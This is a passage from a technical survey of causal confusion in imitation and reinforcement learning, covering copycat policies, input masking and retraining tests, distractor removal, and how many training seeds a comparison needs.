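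In MountainCar and Hopper, one group of agents received the previous action as extra numbers in the observation (one in MountainCar, three in Hopper), and the other group received random noise in their place. In the Atari games, the first group saw the previous action as a small symbol drawn on the screen, and the other group saw the original images.

As the number of demonstrations grew, the policies that did not see the previous action approached the expert's reward. The policies that saw it either needed many more demonstrations to match them or never did. The published curves for MountainCar, Hopper and Pong average five runs. In Pong, the policies that saw the previous action had a lower error on held-out demonstrations but earned a lower reward when they played.

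The MountainCar and Hopper results are more convincing because the masked policies had to learn to ignore noise, which should have put them at a disadvantage. In Pong, the masked policies probably still had some information about the last action, because every observation contained two successive frames and the paddle's movement between them shows roughly what that action was. The symbol made this information much easier to use, which was enough to change what the network learned. The symbol was a redundant input, like the one that could be removed without harm in the regression, but adding it made the policies worse.

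Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a larger scale with human experts in *GABRIL*. They recorded a total of 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games and trained eight policies per game, with and without the symbol. Plain behavioural cloning scored lower with the symbol in all 15 games. The drop ranged from 1% in Freeway to 64% in DemonAttack, with a median of 26%. If the symbol made no difference and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all 15 would fall about once in 33,000 tries.

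Experimenters added these symbols, but real driving data naturally contain similar information. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained cloned policies to drive in the video game GTA V from overhead images. One version also received the car's recent positions.

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on recorded data (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
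| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The policy with history predicted the expert better on held-out recordings than the policy without it, but drove only about half as far. Ordinary overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples, would normally have made those predictions worse. However, the ranges for interventions and collisions are wide, and the table gives no range for distance. History also contains useful information, such as speed, so the result is harder to interpret than one with a planted symbol.

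### A negative retraining drop

The retraining drop is the return with an input minus the return without it. In the driving experiment, with distance as the return, the drop for history is $144.92-268.95=-124.03$. **The retraining drop can be negative**, which means agents trained without the input do better.

Removing history can hurt or help the policy, depending on whether it is tested offline or online. Offline, on recorded data, removing history made the policy worse, raising its perplexity by 0.155, but it made the policy better online, when the policy controlled the car. Both measurements are correct. They differ because the expert chose the actions that led to each observation in the recorded data, while the policy chose them when it was driving.

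Copying the last action is not the only reason a policy can do well offline and poorly online. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, cites a comparison of six algorithms on eight robot manipulation tasks, in which low error on held-out data did not guarantee success. Prediction error alone is therefore weak evidence of how a cloned policy will perform after it is retrained with masked inputs.

Of the two parts of the retraining drop in the previous section, only the change in learning difficulty can be negative, so a negative drop must come from it. "Difficulty" is a slightly misleading name for cloned policies, because training may successfully minimise disagreement with the recordings without producing the policy with the highest return.

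Changing the training method can remove the harm caused by including the previous action as an input. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) lets the policy act during training and rewards it for whole trajectories that resemble the expert's. De Haan and colleagues found no significant difference between GAIL policies with and without the previous action. But GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes of practice on Hopper and never did better than chance on the Atari games.

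The braking policy also shows that the measures from the first section can give very different results for the same feature. On the recorded drives, where the light goes on and off, an attribution method would correctly give the light a high score. Setting the light to "off" at evaluation time changes nothing, because the policy never brakes anyway, so the evaluation-time drop is zero. Retraining without the light improves the driving, so the retraining drop is negative, even though the original policy uses the light heavily.

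The attribution score also depends on which observations are used. When the policy is driving, the light never comes on, so integrated gradients with "off" as the baseline gives the light a score of zero on every observation, as it did for the angle of an upright pole. For cloned policies, it is worth computing scores on both the expert's observations and the policy's own.

This complicates the use of retraining to grade attribution methods. A method that ranks the light first correctly identifies what the policy relies on, but it would fail a test that requires performance to fall when the top-ranked input is removed. An experimenter who looks only for losses would also group the light with harmless, irrelevant inputs. The analysis should check for both gains and losses and report them separately.

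### One network for every mask

Covering the brake light is easy for someone who already knows that it is the problem. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ possible masks, and retraining on each is out of the question for most agents. De Haan and colleagues instead train one network that can act under any mask:

$$\pi_G(X)=f\big([X\odot G,\;G]\big).$$

Here $X$ is the observation and $G$ is a list of $n$ ones and zeros. The product $X\odot G$ sets every input with a zero in $G$ to zero. The network also receives $G$, so it can tell a hidden input from one whose true value is zero. During training, each example gets a random mask $G$, with all masks equally likely, and the network learns to predict the expert's action from the remaining inputs. The network is called a graph-parameterised policy because each mask stands for one hypothesis about which inputs cause the expert's actions.

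The next step is to find a good mask. If the policy can practise in the environment, the search goes as follows:

1. Pick a mask at random, play one episode with it, and record the return.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the return from the mask, with one weight per input.
3. Pick the next mask at random again, but favour inputs with high weights.
4. After a set number of episodes, keep the inputs that the regression favours.

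If an expert is available, the search can use the expert's answers instead of returns. The experimenter collects states by running the network with random masks, selects those where different masks lead to the most different actions, and asks the expert what to do in them. In the car example, these would include states where a pedestrian is in the road and the light is off. The search then favours masks under which the network's actions match the expert's answers.

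On MountainCar and Hopper, searching by return found the correct inputs within tens of episodes, and the rewards came close to those of policies trained without the previous action. Searching by expert queries also found the correct inputs on both, but the final rewards were lower, and this method didn't work on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect stand-in for reward.

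For the games, they compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct images from a short code. In Pong and UpNDown, the search by return did as well as policies trained on compressed images without the symbol, and in Enduro it did better than plain cloning.

The search needs each input to represent something separate. In a test of this, MountainCar's three inputs were mixed by a fixed rotation, which spread the previous action across all of them. Mixing them lowered the reward from −137 to −145 with 30 episodes of search, and from −140 to −165 with 20 expert queries.

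### What the shared network leaves out

Hopper has 14 inputs in this experiment, counting the previous action, so there are 16,384 possible masks. Retraining five times on each mask would take 81,920 training runs, whereas the shared network takes one run plus the search.

But a policy from the shared network differs from the one that separate training would produce, because its weights have to work for every mask at once. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion masks, so the network has probably never trained on the one that the search selects and has to generalise from similar ones.

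One baseline in the experiments gives direct evidence of the difference. It runs the shared network with nothing masked, so the policy receives the same inputs as a plain cloned policy, including the previous action. On MountainCar and Hopper, it got higher reward than the plain policy. Random masking during training had already made the network less dependent on the previous action, so comparing masks within the shared network would understate how much this input harms a policy trained the ordinary way.

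Comparing masks within one network also leaves out the variation between random seeds. The masks all share one training run, and their ranking might differ in another.

The linear regression adds another approximation by assuming that each input changes the return by a fixed amount, regardless of the other inputs. As an invented example, suppose a car's return is 10 when it sees only the road, 8 when it sees the road and the brake light, 4 when it sees only the light, and 0 when it sees neither. The light adds 4 when the road is hidden and subtracts 2 when the road is visible. Averaged over all masks, the light appears helpful, though the best policy doesn't use it. Favouring good masks as the search goes on reduces this problem, because the road is then visible more often.

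The shared network is therefore better for suggesting a mask than for measuring how much performance drops after retraining with it. Once the search has picked a mask, an experimenter can train new policies from scratch with and without it, on enough seeds, using a tiny fraction of the compute needed to try every mask.

Reinforcement learning makes sharing harder, because the agent gathers different experience under each mask. *ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) dealt with this by choosing one mask per episode and storing the experience with its mask. It limited the search to four masks in a taxi task and three in a traffic task.

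In the traffic task, an agent follows another car towards a traffic light. The movement of the car in front usually shows whether to go, and the agent needs this information to avoid a collision. But at a red light the agent should ignore that car, which might run the light, so no single mask is right for the whole task.

Gajcin and Dusparic deliberately trained an agent that ignored the traffic light and followed the car in front, and their method detected the fault. They then retrained the agent with a different set of inputs at red lights, and the fault disappeared. But they also changed the training environment so that the car in front sometimes ran the light. That change alone might have taught the agent not to follow the car, so the experiment doesn't show that masking fixed the fault.

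### Finding the mask without rewards or an expert

Later methods are meant to avoid both the practice episodes and the expert queries. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes two that change how a driving network is trained. One hides the car's past positions in half of the training examples, and the other adds a penalty when the network's internal activity carries too much information about past actions. Both weaken the network's dependence on the past but don't rule it out.

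Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, choose a fixed mask by controlling how each demonstration starts. At the first step, the expert hasn't acted yet, so a display of its last action has no action to show. If the experimenter also picks the starting state at random, no earlier event can make the display correlate with that state.

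Their algorithm checks whether each input's first value depends on some part of the starting state that also predicts what the expert does over the next few steps. If not, the algorithm hides that input throughout training. They prove that, given enough demonstrations, this never hides an input that the expert uses. The proof assumes, among other things, that the expert follows the same rule at every step and isn't itself misled by irrelevant inputs.

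The guarantee works in only one direction, because an input that depends on the starting state but doesn't affect the expert's decisions can pass both checks and stay visible.

Pfrommer and colleagues tested the method on images of cart-pole and a two-jointed arm, adding a coloured square to the first and a dot to the second to show the last action. They compared it with plain cloning and with policies given images in which the square or dot was covered by hand, using five runs each. On cart-pole, the automatic mask performed almost as well as the manual one. On the arm, it was clearly better than plain cloning but worse than the manual mask, probably because the compressed image code didn't fully separate the dot from the arm.

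Banayeeanzade and colleagues used the expert's gaze instead. They tracked where the human players looked, assuming that people look at what matters for their decisions, and added a term to the training loss that pushes the network's activity towards those parts of the image. The policy doesn't need gaze data once it is trained. The method raised scores over plain cloning by an average of 27% with the previous-action symbol on the screen and 13% without it. In a driving simulator, it improved on plain cloning by about 8%, both on familiar routes and on new combinations of weather and light.

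In 11 of the 15 games, however, plain cloning without the symbol scored higher than gaze-trained policies with it (8,646 versus 5,840 in Qbert). Gaze data help when nobody knows what to hide, but they don't fully replace hiding it. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also say their method isn't designed to stop a policy from copying its past actions over time, which is the problem in the driving experiment with history.

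### Do current imitators still copy?

Many robot policies now avoid the problem by leaving history out. Whether they would still copy if they had it is less clear. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, tested this by letting trained policies act and then fitting a small network to predict each action from the one before. They compared its error with the error of the same kind of network on the expert's actions:

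$$\text{predictability ratio}=\frac{\text{error on the expert's actions}}{\text{error on the policy's actions}} .$$

A ratio above 1 means the policy's actions follow from the previous ones more closely than the expert's do, which is a sign of copying.

On three simulated manipulation tasks, policies trained by regression, the older method, had ratios above 1. Diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them step by step into a sequence of actions, had ratios far below 1, meaning their actions depended on the previous ones roughly 10 to 100 times less than the expert's did. Copying would certainly not produce such low ratios, though they might partly reflect randomness in how these policies generate actions.

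Yet across six simulated tasks, the diffusion policies, which didn't copy, clearly succeeded less often when they received 16 time steps of history. The regression policies, which did copy, showed no such fall. A negative retraining drop for history is therefore poor evidence that a policy copies its last action. It shows that the input made this kind of training go worse, but doesn't identify the mechanism.

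Torne and colleagues then trained diffusion policies to reconstruct their past actions as well as predict future ones. They tested these on four real-robot tasks that require memory, such as counting scoops or telling an old mug from its replacement. Policies without history succeeded 15% of the time on average. Policies with history and ordinary training had success rates close to zero on three of the four tasks. Policies with history and the extra objective succeeded 70% of the time on average. The history contained information that the tasks required, and the training objective determined whether the policies benefited from it.

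More recent robot experiments also give mixed results. In *BPP* (2026), simply adding history made policies worse on two of four real-robot tasks and helped only modestly on the others. This time some of the failures did look like copying. In a marshmallow task, the robot sometimes made the dropping motion while holding nothing, as if replaying a demonstration.

Other misleading correlations persist in much larger models. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested robot policies that take images and written instructions. When told to pack a burger and then fries, some went straight to the fries. The paper attributes this to causal confusion about which steps are already complete. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) describes a simpler case, in which a robot's actions come to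 depend on the surroundings instead of the cube it should pick up.

More demonstrations seem to help, as they did in 2019 for some of the policies that saw the previous action. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) finds that more data substantially reduces the harm from long histories, and that the amount needed depends on the architecture and on how difficult the movements are. Yue, Salia and colleagues make a similar claim for game-playing agents in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (2026), for which they released more than 8,300 hours of human play. Few robot data sets are close to that size, and the most successful manipulation policies still see only the current moment and perhaps one recent frame.

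## Distractor inputs in continuous control: features the agent controls, needs or uses

The cloned policies improved when an experimenter hid the right input, but finding that input usually took prior knowledge, practice episodes or an expert's answers. An agent that can act freely can instead vary its own actions and check which inputs change in response. Liu (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, turns this into a method called Interventional Boundary Discovery (IBD), which needs no rewards or trained policy. IBD is designed to remove distractors, inputs such as room temperature or lighting that the agent receives but can't influence.

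### Which inputs respond to the agent's actions

Liu defines an agent's "sphere of influence" as the set of inputs whose later values change in distribution when the experimenter sets one of the agent's actions. The procedure for finding it is short:

1. Run 80 baseline episodes of 200 steps with a hand-written probe policy that moves the motors in sine waves, with some noise and a weak reaction to the robot's state.
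2. Run 80 more episodes in which every action is an independent random draw from the allowed range.
3. In each episode, measure how much each input typically moves over 1, 5 and 10 steps.
4. Test whether that movement differs between the two groups of episodes.
5. Correct for the number of tests, keep every input with a significant difference at any of the three lags, and set the others to zero in all later training.

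A robot's joints move differently under smooth waves than under random jitter, while the room temperature drifts the same way under both. The actions in step 2 are random, so no hidden common cause can link them to an input. The longer lags are meant to catch effects that take several steps to appear. The 160 episodes total 32,000 steps, compared with 300,000 for training one agent.

The movement of input $i$ at lag $h$ is the average absolute change over successive windows of $h$ steps,

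$$\Delta_i^h=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|o^{(i)}_{t+kh}-o^{(i)}_{t+(k-1)h}\big| ,$$

where $o^{(i)}$ is the input's value and $K$ is the number of windows in the episode. Each episode contributes one number per input and lag, so the samples are independent. Welch's t-test then compares the two group means without assuming equal variances:

$$t=\frac{\bar\Delta_{\text{base}}-\bar\Delta_{\text{random}}}{\sqrt{s^2_{\text{base}}/80+s^2_{\text{random}}/80}} .$$

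A robot with 6 real inputs and 50 distractors requires 168 of these tests, 150 of them on distractors. At the 5% level, about seven or eight of the 150 would be significant by chance. Liu therefore applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th value is at most $0.05\,k/m$, and accepts the first $k$ as significant. The correction is meant to keep the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted results below 5%.

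The guarantee holds only if the tests are independent or positively related in a particular way. In a later check with 60 runs, the actual share of false discoveries was 8.7%. The stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which allows any kind of dependence, reduced that share to zero, and the share of real inputs found fell only from 97.5% to 95.4%.

The statistic also fails to detect an action's effect when the action shifts an input's average level without changing how much the input moves, because $\Delta$ stays the same. When Liu added six inputs that respond this way to each of three tasks, the method missed nearly all of them. With a second family of tests on average levels, it found all six every time.

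Otherwise the test is very sensitive. In a simulation, IBD reliably detected an input when the agent's actions contributed only about 5% to the input's dynamics and an outside process contributed the rest. An input's membership in the sphere of influence therefore doesn't show how much control the agent has over it.

### Removing distractors as a retraining test

Liu tried the method on six simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, adding 6, 50 or 100 distractors to the original inputs. The smallest set contains signals that wander or oscillate on their own and look unlike real sensor readings. The larger sets also contain signals that drift as the episode progresses, and mimics, which are random processes tuned to match the scale, variance and autocorrelation of real readings. Liu tested three tasks with all three numbers of distractors and the other three with only 50, for a total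 of 12 settings.

In each setting, five agents trained on all inputs, five on only the original inputs (the true mask), and five on the inputs IBD selected (the discovered mask). All used soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. The table gives average returns, out of a maximum of 1,000.

| Task (original inputs) | Distractors | Distractors per original input | All inputs | True mask | Discovered mask | All inputs minus true mask |
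|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (24) | 6 | 0.3 | 857 | 785 | 854 | 72 |
| Walker | 50 | 2.1 | 902 | 785 | 792 | 117 |
| Walker | 100 | 4.2 | 414 | 785 | 842 | −371 |
| Cheetah (17) | 6 | 0.4 | 508 | 472 | 429 | 36 |
| Cheetah | 50 | 2.9 | 113 | 472 | 479 | −359 |
| Cheetah | 100 | 5.9 | 63 | 472 | 436 | −409 |
| Reacher (6) | 6 | 1.0 | 748 | 925 | 939 | −177 |
| Reacher | 50 | 8.3 | 12 | 925 | 929 | −913 |
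| Reacher | 100 | 16.7 | 8 | 925 | 907 | −917 |
| Cart-pole swing-up (5) | 50 | 10.0 | 725 | 821 | 834 | −96 |
| Finger (9) | 50 | 5.6 | 365 | 775 | 587 | −410 |
| Hopper (15) | 50 | 3.3 | 0 | 6 | 6 | −6 |

The last column is the retraining drop for the distractors, so a negative number means removing them helps. The original inputs already describe the robot's state, so the distractors add no information the task requires. The gains must therefore come from easier learning. Liu accepts that a large enough network with enough training could learn to ignore the distractors, so the results apply to this training procedure, which used networks with two layers of 256 units.

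The comparison removes all the distractors at once, so it doesn't show which ones do harm. The true mask is sufficient for good performance on most of these tasks, but some of its inputs may be unnecessary, as may some of the A1's key sensors.

Agents with the true mask never receive the distractors, so the same five walker agents serve as the comparison at all three levels. An unlucky set of seeds would affect all three differences, and this may have happened. With 50 distractors, agents with all inputs averaged 902 and those with the discovered mask averaged 792. Liu attributes the 792 to three or four original inputs that the discovered masks sometimes missed, but chance is a better explanation, because agents with the true mask missed none and averaged 785, with a standard deviation of 128.

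Liu concludes that training on all inputs degrades sharply beyond roughly three distractors per relevant input. This threshold is based on the walker, cheetah and reacher, each tested with only three distractor counts. The reacher's performance collapsed between one and eight distractors per relevant input, and Liu tested nothing in between. Cart-pole doesn't fit the rule, since its agents kept 88% of the true-mask return with ten distractors per relevant input. Distractors can ruin training, but the ratio at which they do so seems to depend heavily on the task.

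### Selection by correlation

For comparison, Liu selected inputs using ordinary recordings, in which the actions were not randomised. One method ranked inputs by their mutual information with the actions. Another used the variance left after predicting each input, and a third measured how much knowing the action improved a prediction of the input's next value. Liu gave each method the number of original inputs to keep, an advantage that IBD did not have.

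These selection methods often did worse than using all inputs. On the walker with 50 distractors, returns fell from 902 with all inputs to 129 with mutual information, 84 with variance and 220 with the prediction method. On the reacher with 50 distractors, five of the six inputs with the highest mutual information were distractors, so selection removed most of the true inputs and the return was 12.

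An attribution method did no better. Liu trained a network to predict the next observation and scored each input by the gradient of its predicted value with respect to the actions. Agents trained on the top-scoring inputs reached 5 on the reacher and 56 on cart-pole. The attribution scores came from a model of the environment, so these results are not evidence about attribution scores for a policy.

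Confounding, which Liu blames, can't be the whole explanation. It requires a hidden common cause that makes a distractor correlate with the actions, but the mimics run independently of the robot. Their true mutual information with its actions is therefore zero, and a high score for one is an estimation error. On the cheetah with six distractors, there were no mimics, and selection by mutual information could have replaced at most six of the 17 original inputs. The return still fell from 508 to 161, which suggests that the method discarded inputs the agent needed.

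The theoretical argument also has a gap. Liu claims that the agent's actions have no effect on a distractor equal to a real input plus a little noise. But actions that change the real input's future values also change the copy's, so the copy belongs to the sphere of influence as Liu defines it.

A separate experiment is more convincing because it has a real hidden cause. Liu added 12 inputs driven by a hidden process that also influenced the recorded actions. Selection by mutual information accepted an average of 11.8 of them on the walker, 9.6 on the cheetah and 4.0 on the reacher. IBD, which randomises the actions to remove the hidden process's influence on them, accepted 0.2 on the walker and none on the others, so randomising does solve the problem it is designed for.

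### A goal the arm cannot move

Whether an agent controls an input, whether it needs that input and whether its trained policy uses it are three different questions. For example, a hypothetical robot arm has to touch a goal on a table. The goal's position is random in each episode and fixed until the episode ends. The arm receives its joint angles, the goal's coordinates on the table, the temperature of its motors and the brightness of a flickering lamp. The temperature rises when the motors work hard but has no effect on the arm's movement or reward.

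| Input | Do the actions affect it? | Does training need it for a high return? | Does the trained policy use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angles | yes | yes | yes |
| Goal coordinates | no | yes | yes |
| Motor temperature | yes | no | possibly |
| Lamp brightness | no | no | possibly |

Each column requires a different experiment. Randomising the actions tests whether the agent controls a feature, retraining without the input tests whether the agent needs it, and changing the input to a trained policy tests whether the policy uses it. Temperature and brightness are marked "possibly" in the last column because the answers can differ between training runs.

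IBD would mask the goal's coordinates. They don't change during an episode, so $\Delta$ is zero in all 160 probe episodes. Testing their average levels wouldn't help, because the goal's position has the same distribution whichever actions the arm takes. An agent trained with this mask would have to reach for the goal without knowing where it was.

Liu's definitions don't cover an input that the agent needs but doesn't control. They divide the observation into a part that responds to the agent's actions and distractors. The paper's opening example lists a target's position among the things an arm's motor commands influence, which is wrong if the target is fixed and its position is measured relative to the table. The example also counts a nearby person's movements as a distraction, although an arm that must avoid hitting the person needs information about those movements.

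The problem doesn't appear in the experiments because the reacher task encodes the target's position relative to the arm. The agent receives the vector from the arm's fingertip to the target, which changes whenever the arm moves, and IBD found all six original inputs at every distractor level. Given the joint angles, that vector and the target's coordinates on the table carry the same information. Rewriting the observation can therefore move a needed input in or out of the sphere of influence.

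Other researchers have described this limitation for methods that learn a compressed representation of the observation. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) uses the same example of a goal that the agent can't control, and addresses the limitation by letting the representation change while the agent learns from rewards. In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) prove more generally that a representation that keeps whatever is needed to infer the agent's actions from successive states can be insufficient for the best policy.

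They also prove that requiring the representation to predict the current reward doesn't fix this. In their counterexample, two states give the same reward now, but taking the same action in each leads to different rewards next. The invented arm has this problem if it is rewarded only for touching the goal. Until then the reward is zero wherever the goal is, so the representation can predict the current reward without keeping the goal's coordinates.

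Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, separately varied whether the agent controlled a feature and whether that feature was relevant to its reward. The feature was a patch in small synthetic images that was either on or off. In the relevant conditions, the agent earned a reward for matching its action to the patch. When the patch changed at random and the agent couldn't affect it, a representation trained to capture controllable features revealed the patch's state with 52% accuracy, about the same as guessing. A representation trained partly on rewards revealed it with 100% accuracy, and did not retain the patch when it was irrelevant.

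Giving rewards on only 2% of steps raised accuracy to 77%. But each reward in this task arrives immediately, so the result may not carry over to an arm that must move for several seconds before it touches anything.

"Relevant" has more than one meaning. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) calls an uncontrollable variable control-relevant if it affects how the controllable ones change. Wind pushing on the arm would qualify, but the goal would not, because it affects only the reward.

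The simplest remedy is to start with IBD's mask, then add the rejected inputs back in natural groups and retrain. If returns rise when the goal coordinates are added back, the agent needed them. This takes more training runs, but skipping it could lead to a wrong diagnosis. Liu suggests that if agents do badly both with all inputs and with the true mask, as on the hopper, the difficulty lies in exploration or the reward. Outside a benchmark, however, nobody has the true mask. If the arm failed with all inputs because of distractors, and with the discovered mask because the goal was missing, an engineer who treated the discovered mask as the true one would wrongly blame exploration.

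A faulty mask can also harm learned simulators of an environment. Ghosh (2026) reports in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* that a corrupted causal mask was worse than no mask, and that simulators without a mask did as well as masked ones trained on the same data.

### Cart-pole with eight shortcuts

An agent can also rely on inputs that it doesn't need. In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey with its own experiments, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) added eight spurious inputs to cart-pole's usual four. The extra inputs carried a signal correlated with the best action during training but were pure noise in the final test.

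One group of agents received all 12 inputs, and the other received only the four core ones. Both groups trained for 50,000 steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another standard algorithm. The survey used three to five seeds per experiment. The returns below are the number of steps survived, up to 500.

| Version of the task | Inputs | Return with working shortcuts | Return with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
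| Standard | core only | 500 | 500 |
| Standard | all 12 | 416 | 15 |
| Pole twice as long | core only | 487 | 487 |
| Pole twice as long | all 12 | 460 | 23 |
| Pole three times as heavy | core only | 346 | 347 |
| Pole three times as heavy | all 12 | 490 | 14 |

On the standard task, agents trained with all inputs survived 401 fewer steps when noise replaced the eight shortcut inputs (the evaluation-time drop), so their policies clearly used the shortcuts. Agents trained without the shortcuts survived 84 steps longer than those agents did with working shortcuts (a retraining drop of −84), so training didn't need them. This resembles the cloned drivers' causal confusion, except that these agents learned from rewards.

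With the heavy pole, agents without the shortcuts averaged 346 steps under training conditions, compared with 490 for agents that had them. The four core inputs describe the cart and pole completely, so missing information can't explain the 144-step difference. Learning to balance a heavy pole in 50,000 training steps was probably harder without the shortcuts, though with so few seeds some of the difference may be chance. If the standard for "needed" is a return of 450 under training conditions, this procedure needs the shortcuts for the heavy pole, even though removing them greatly improves performance under test conditions.

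da Costa Cunha and colleagues call the core-only agent "CausalPPO", but it does nothing to discover causes. The experimenters had added the spurious inputs themselves and knew which ones to hide. IBD would probably not have found them. The best action depends on how the pole is leaning, which depends on the agent's earlier pushes, so a signal that tracks the best action also responds to what the agent does. By that test the shortcuts belong in the mask, alongside the pole's angle.

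## A trading agent and 21 seeds: how many training runs a comparison needs

A few seeds were enough to show how badly the cart-pole agents did when noise replaced their shortcut inputs. Many useful inputs add far less to an agent's return, and the number of training runs needed to detect an effect grows quickly as the effect shrinks.

### An agent that receives scores for the news

Yerra and Allam (2026), in *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions*, trained agents to trade 30 stocks from the NASDAQ-100 index. Each day the agent receives 421 numbers: its cash, each stock's price, the number of shares the agent holds in each, eight technical indicators per stock, and four scores per stock. A language model derived these scores from news articles, rating sentiment, risk, confidence in the outlook and expected volatility from 1 to 5. A stock with no recent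 news gets a neutral 3 on all four. The agents learned with a version of PPO on prices from 2013 to 2018 and were tested on 2019 to 2023.

To see whether the news mattered, Yerra and Allam set all four kinds of score to 3 during the test. For one trained agent, this raised the cumulative return over the five years from 190.4% to 196.8%. Setting only the confidence scores to 3 instead lowered it from 190.4% to 185.1%. Taken at face value, these results mean that the confidence scores help this agent but the four kinds of score together harm it.

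They then repeated the test on agents from 21 seeds (means and standard deviations):

| Measure | Scores visible | Scores set to neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative return (%) | 195.0 ± 44.2 | 190.9 ± 42.6 |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.920 ± 0.096 | 0.907 ± 0.094 |

The Sharpe ratio is average return divided by the volatility of returns. On average the scores now seem to help slightly, but a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the changes within each agent, gave a p-value of about 0.25 to 0.31. Changes this large would be common even if the scores made no difference.

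Yerra and Allam did not retrain the masked agents. Both columns come from the same 21 sets of trained weights, so 0.013 is the average drop from masking at evaluation. The drop after retraining could be larger, smaller or negative. Yerra and Allam warn that masking at evaluation does not replace retraining, but they still cite the higher average with visible scores as support for the value of the news signals. That difference may be due to chance, so it is not enough to support their conclusion.

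The paper calls the single agent's 6-point gain noise because it is smaller than the standard deviation between seeds, which it gives as 17 points in the text and about 44 in the table. The gain probably is noise, but both returns come from the same agent, so it should be compared with how much the change caused by masking varies from agent to agent, not with either of those figures.

### Seeds needed to detect a difference of 0.013

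Suppose that someone trained new agents without the news scores and wanted to detect a drop of the same size. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation between seeds, $\delta$ the true difference, and $n$ the number of seeds in each group. The difference between the two group averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. A two-sided test at the 5% level counts a difference as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen in 80% of experiments (a power of 80%), the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, so

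$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\approx\frac{15.7}{d^2},\qquad d=\frac{\delta}{\sigma}.$$

With $\delta=0.013$ and $\sigma=0.095$, the standardised difference $d$ is about 0.14 and $n$ is roughly 840 seeds per group. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation ($d=1$) takes only 16 seeds per group. The formula treats the group averages as normally distributed and $\sigma$ as known. Having to estimate $\sigma$ adds about one seed per group when $d=1$.

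Training one agent took about 45 minutes on a single workstation, so it is easy to convert the seeds into time:

| Difference in Sharpe ratio | In standard deviations | Seeds per group | Time for both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.095 | 1 | 16 | 1 day |
| 0.048 | 0.5 | 63 | 4 days |
| 0.024 | 0.25 | 251 | 16 days |
| 0.013 | 0.14 | 840 | 52 days |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of seeds needed. With 21 seeds in each of two separately trained groups, a test would detect a true difference of 0.013 only about 7% of the time. It would have 80% power only for differences of about 0.08 or more. The study did find one larger difference. Seven agents trained with soft actor-critic on the same inputs had an average Sharpe ratio of 1.059, compared with 0.920 for the 21 PPO agents (p = 0.027).

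The figure of 840 is not a general requirement for trading agents. The 0.013 is very uncertain and does not measure a retraining drop, so a better choice for $\delta$ is the smallest drop that would matter to whoever uses the result.

Recent guidance for language models gives similar numbers. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) applies the same formula to models trained by reinforcement learning whose scores vary by about 5 percentage points between seeds. Detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per group, and detecting a 2-point gain takes about 99. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that differences between seeds exceeded the effect of every change to the data or training recipe it tested. It estimates that detecting its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per group, and detecting a 3.2-point effect would take about 40.

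These calculations depend heavily on $\sigma$, which is hard to estimate from a small pilot study. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) show that an estimate from five runs can easily be 40% too low. In their example, an experimenter with such an estimate would plan for 7 seeds when the comparison needs 17. They recommend doing at least 20 pilot runs, then using more seeds than the formula gives.

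Reducing $\sigma$ sometimes takes less compute than adding seeds. In one of Verma's comparisons, changing the training set-up cut the standard deviation to about a third, which reduced the number of seeds needed from 56 to about 7.

### Seeds, episodes and trading days

The sample size is the number of trained agents, not the number of test episodes, so the $\sigma$ in the formula must be the spread between separately trained agents. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares a learning algorithm to a subspecies of laboratory rat and each trained agent to one animal. *Measuring Interventional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Avery, Kenney and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point more formally, treating each retraining as a draw from the distribution of policies that a procedure can produce.

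If an experimenter trains $n$ agents and tests each on $m$ episodes, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2}{nm}.$$

In an invented example, returns have a standard deviation of 50 between agents and 100 between episodes of the same agent. Five agents with a thousand episodes each give a mean return with a standard error of about 22. Treating the 5,000 episodes as independent would give a standard error of 1.6, which is 14 times too small. Running more episodes reduces only the error from variation between episodes, which is already negligible here.

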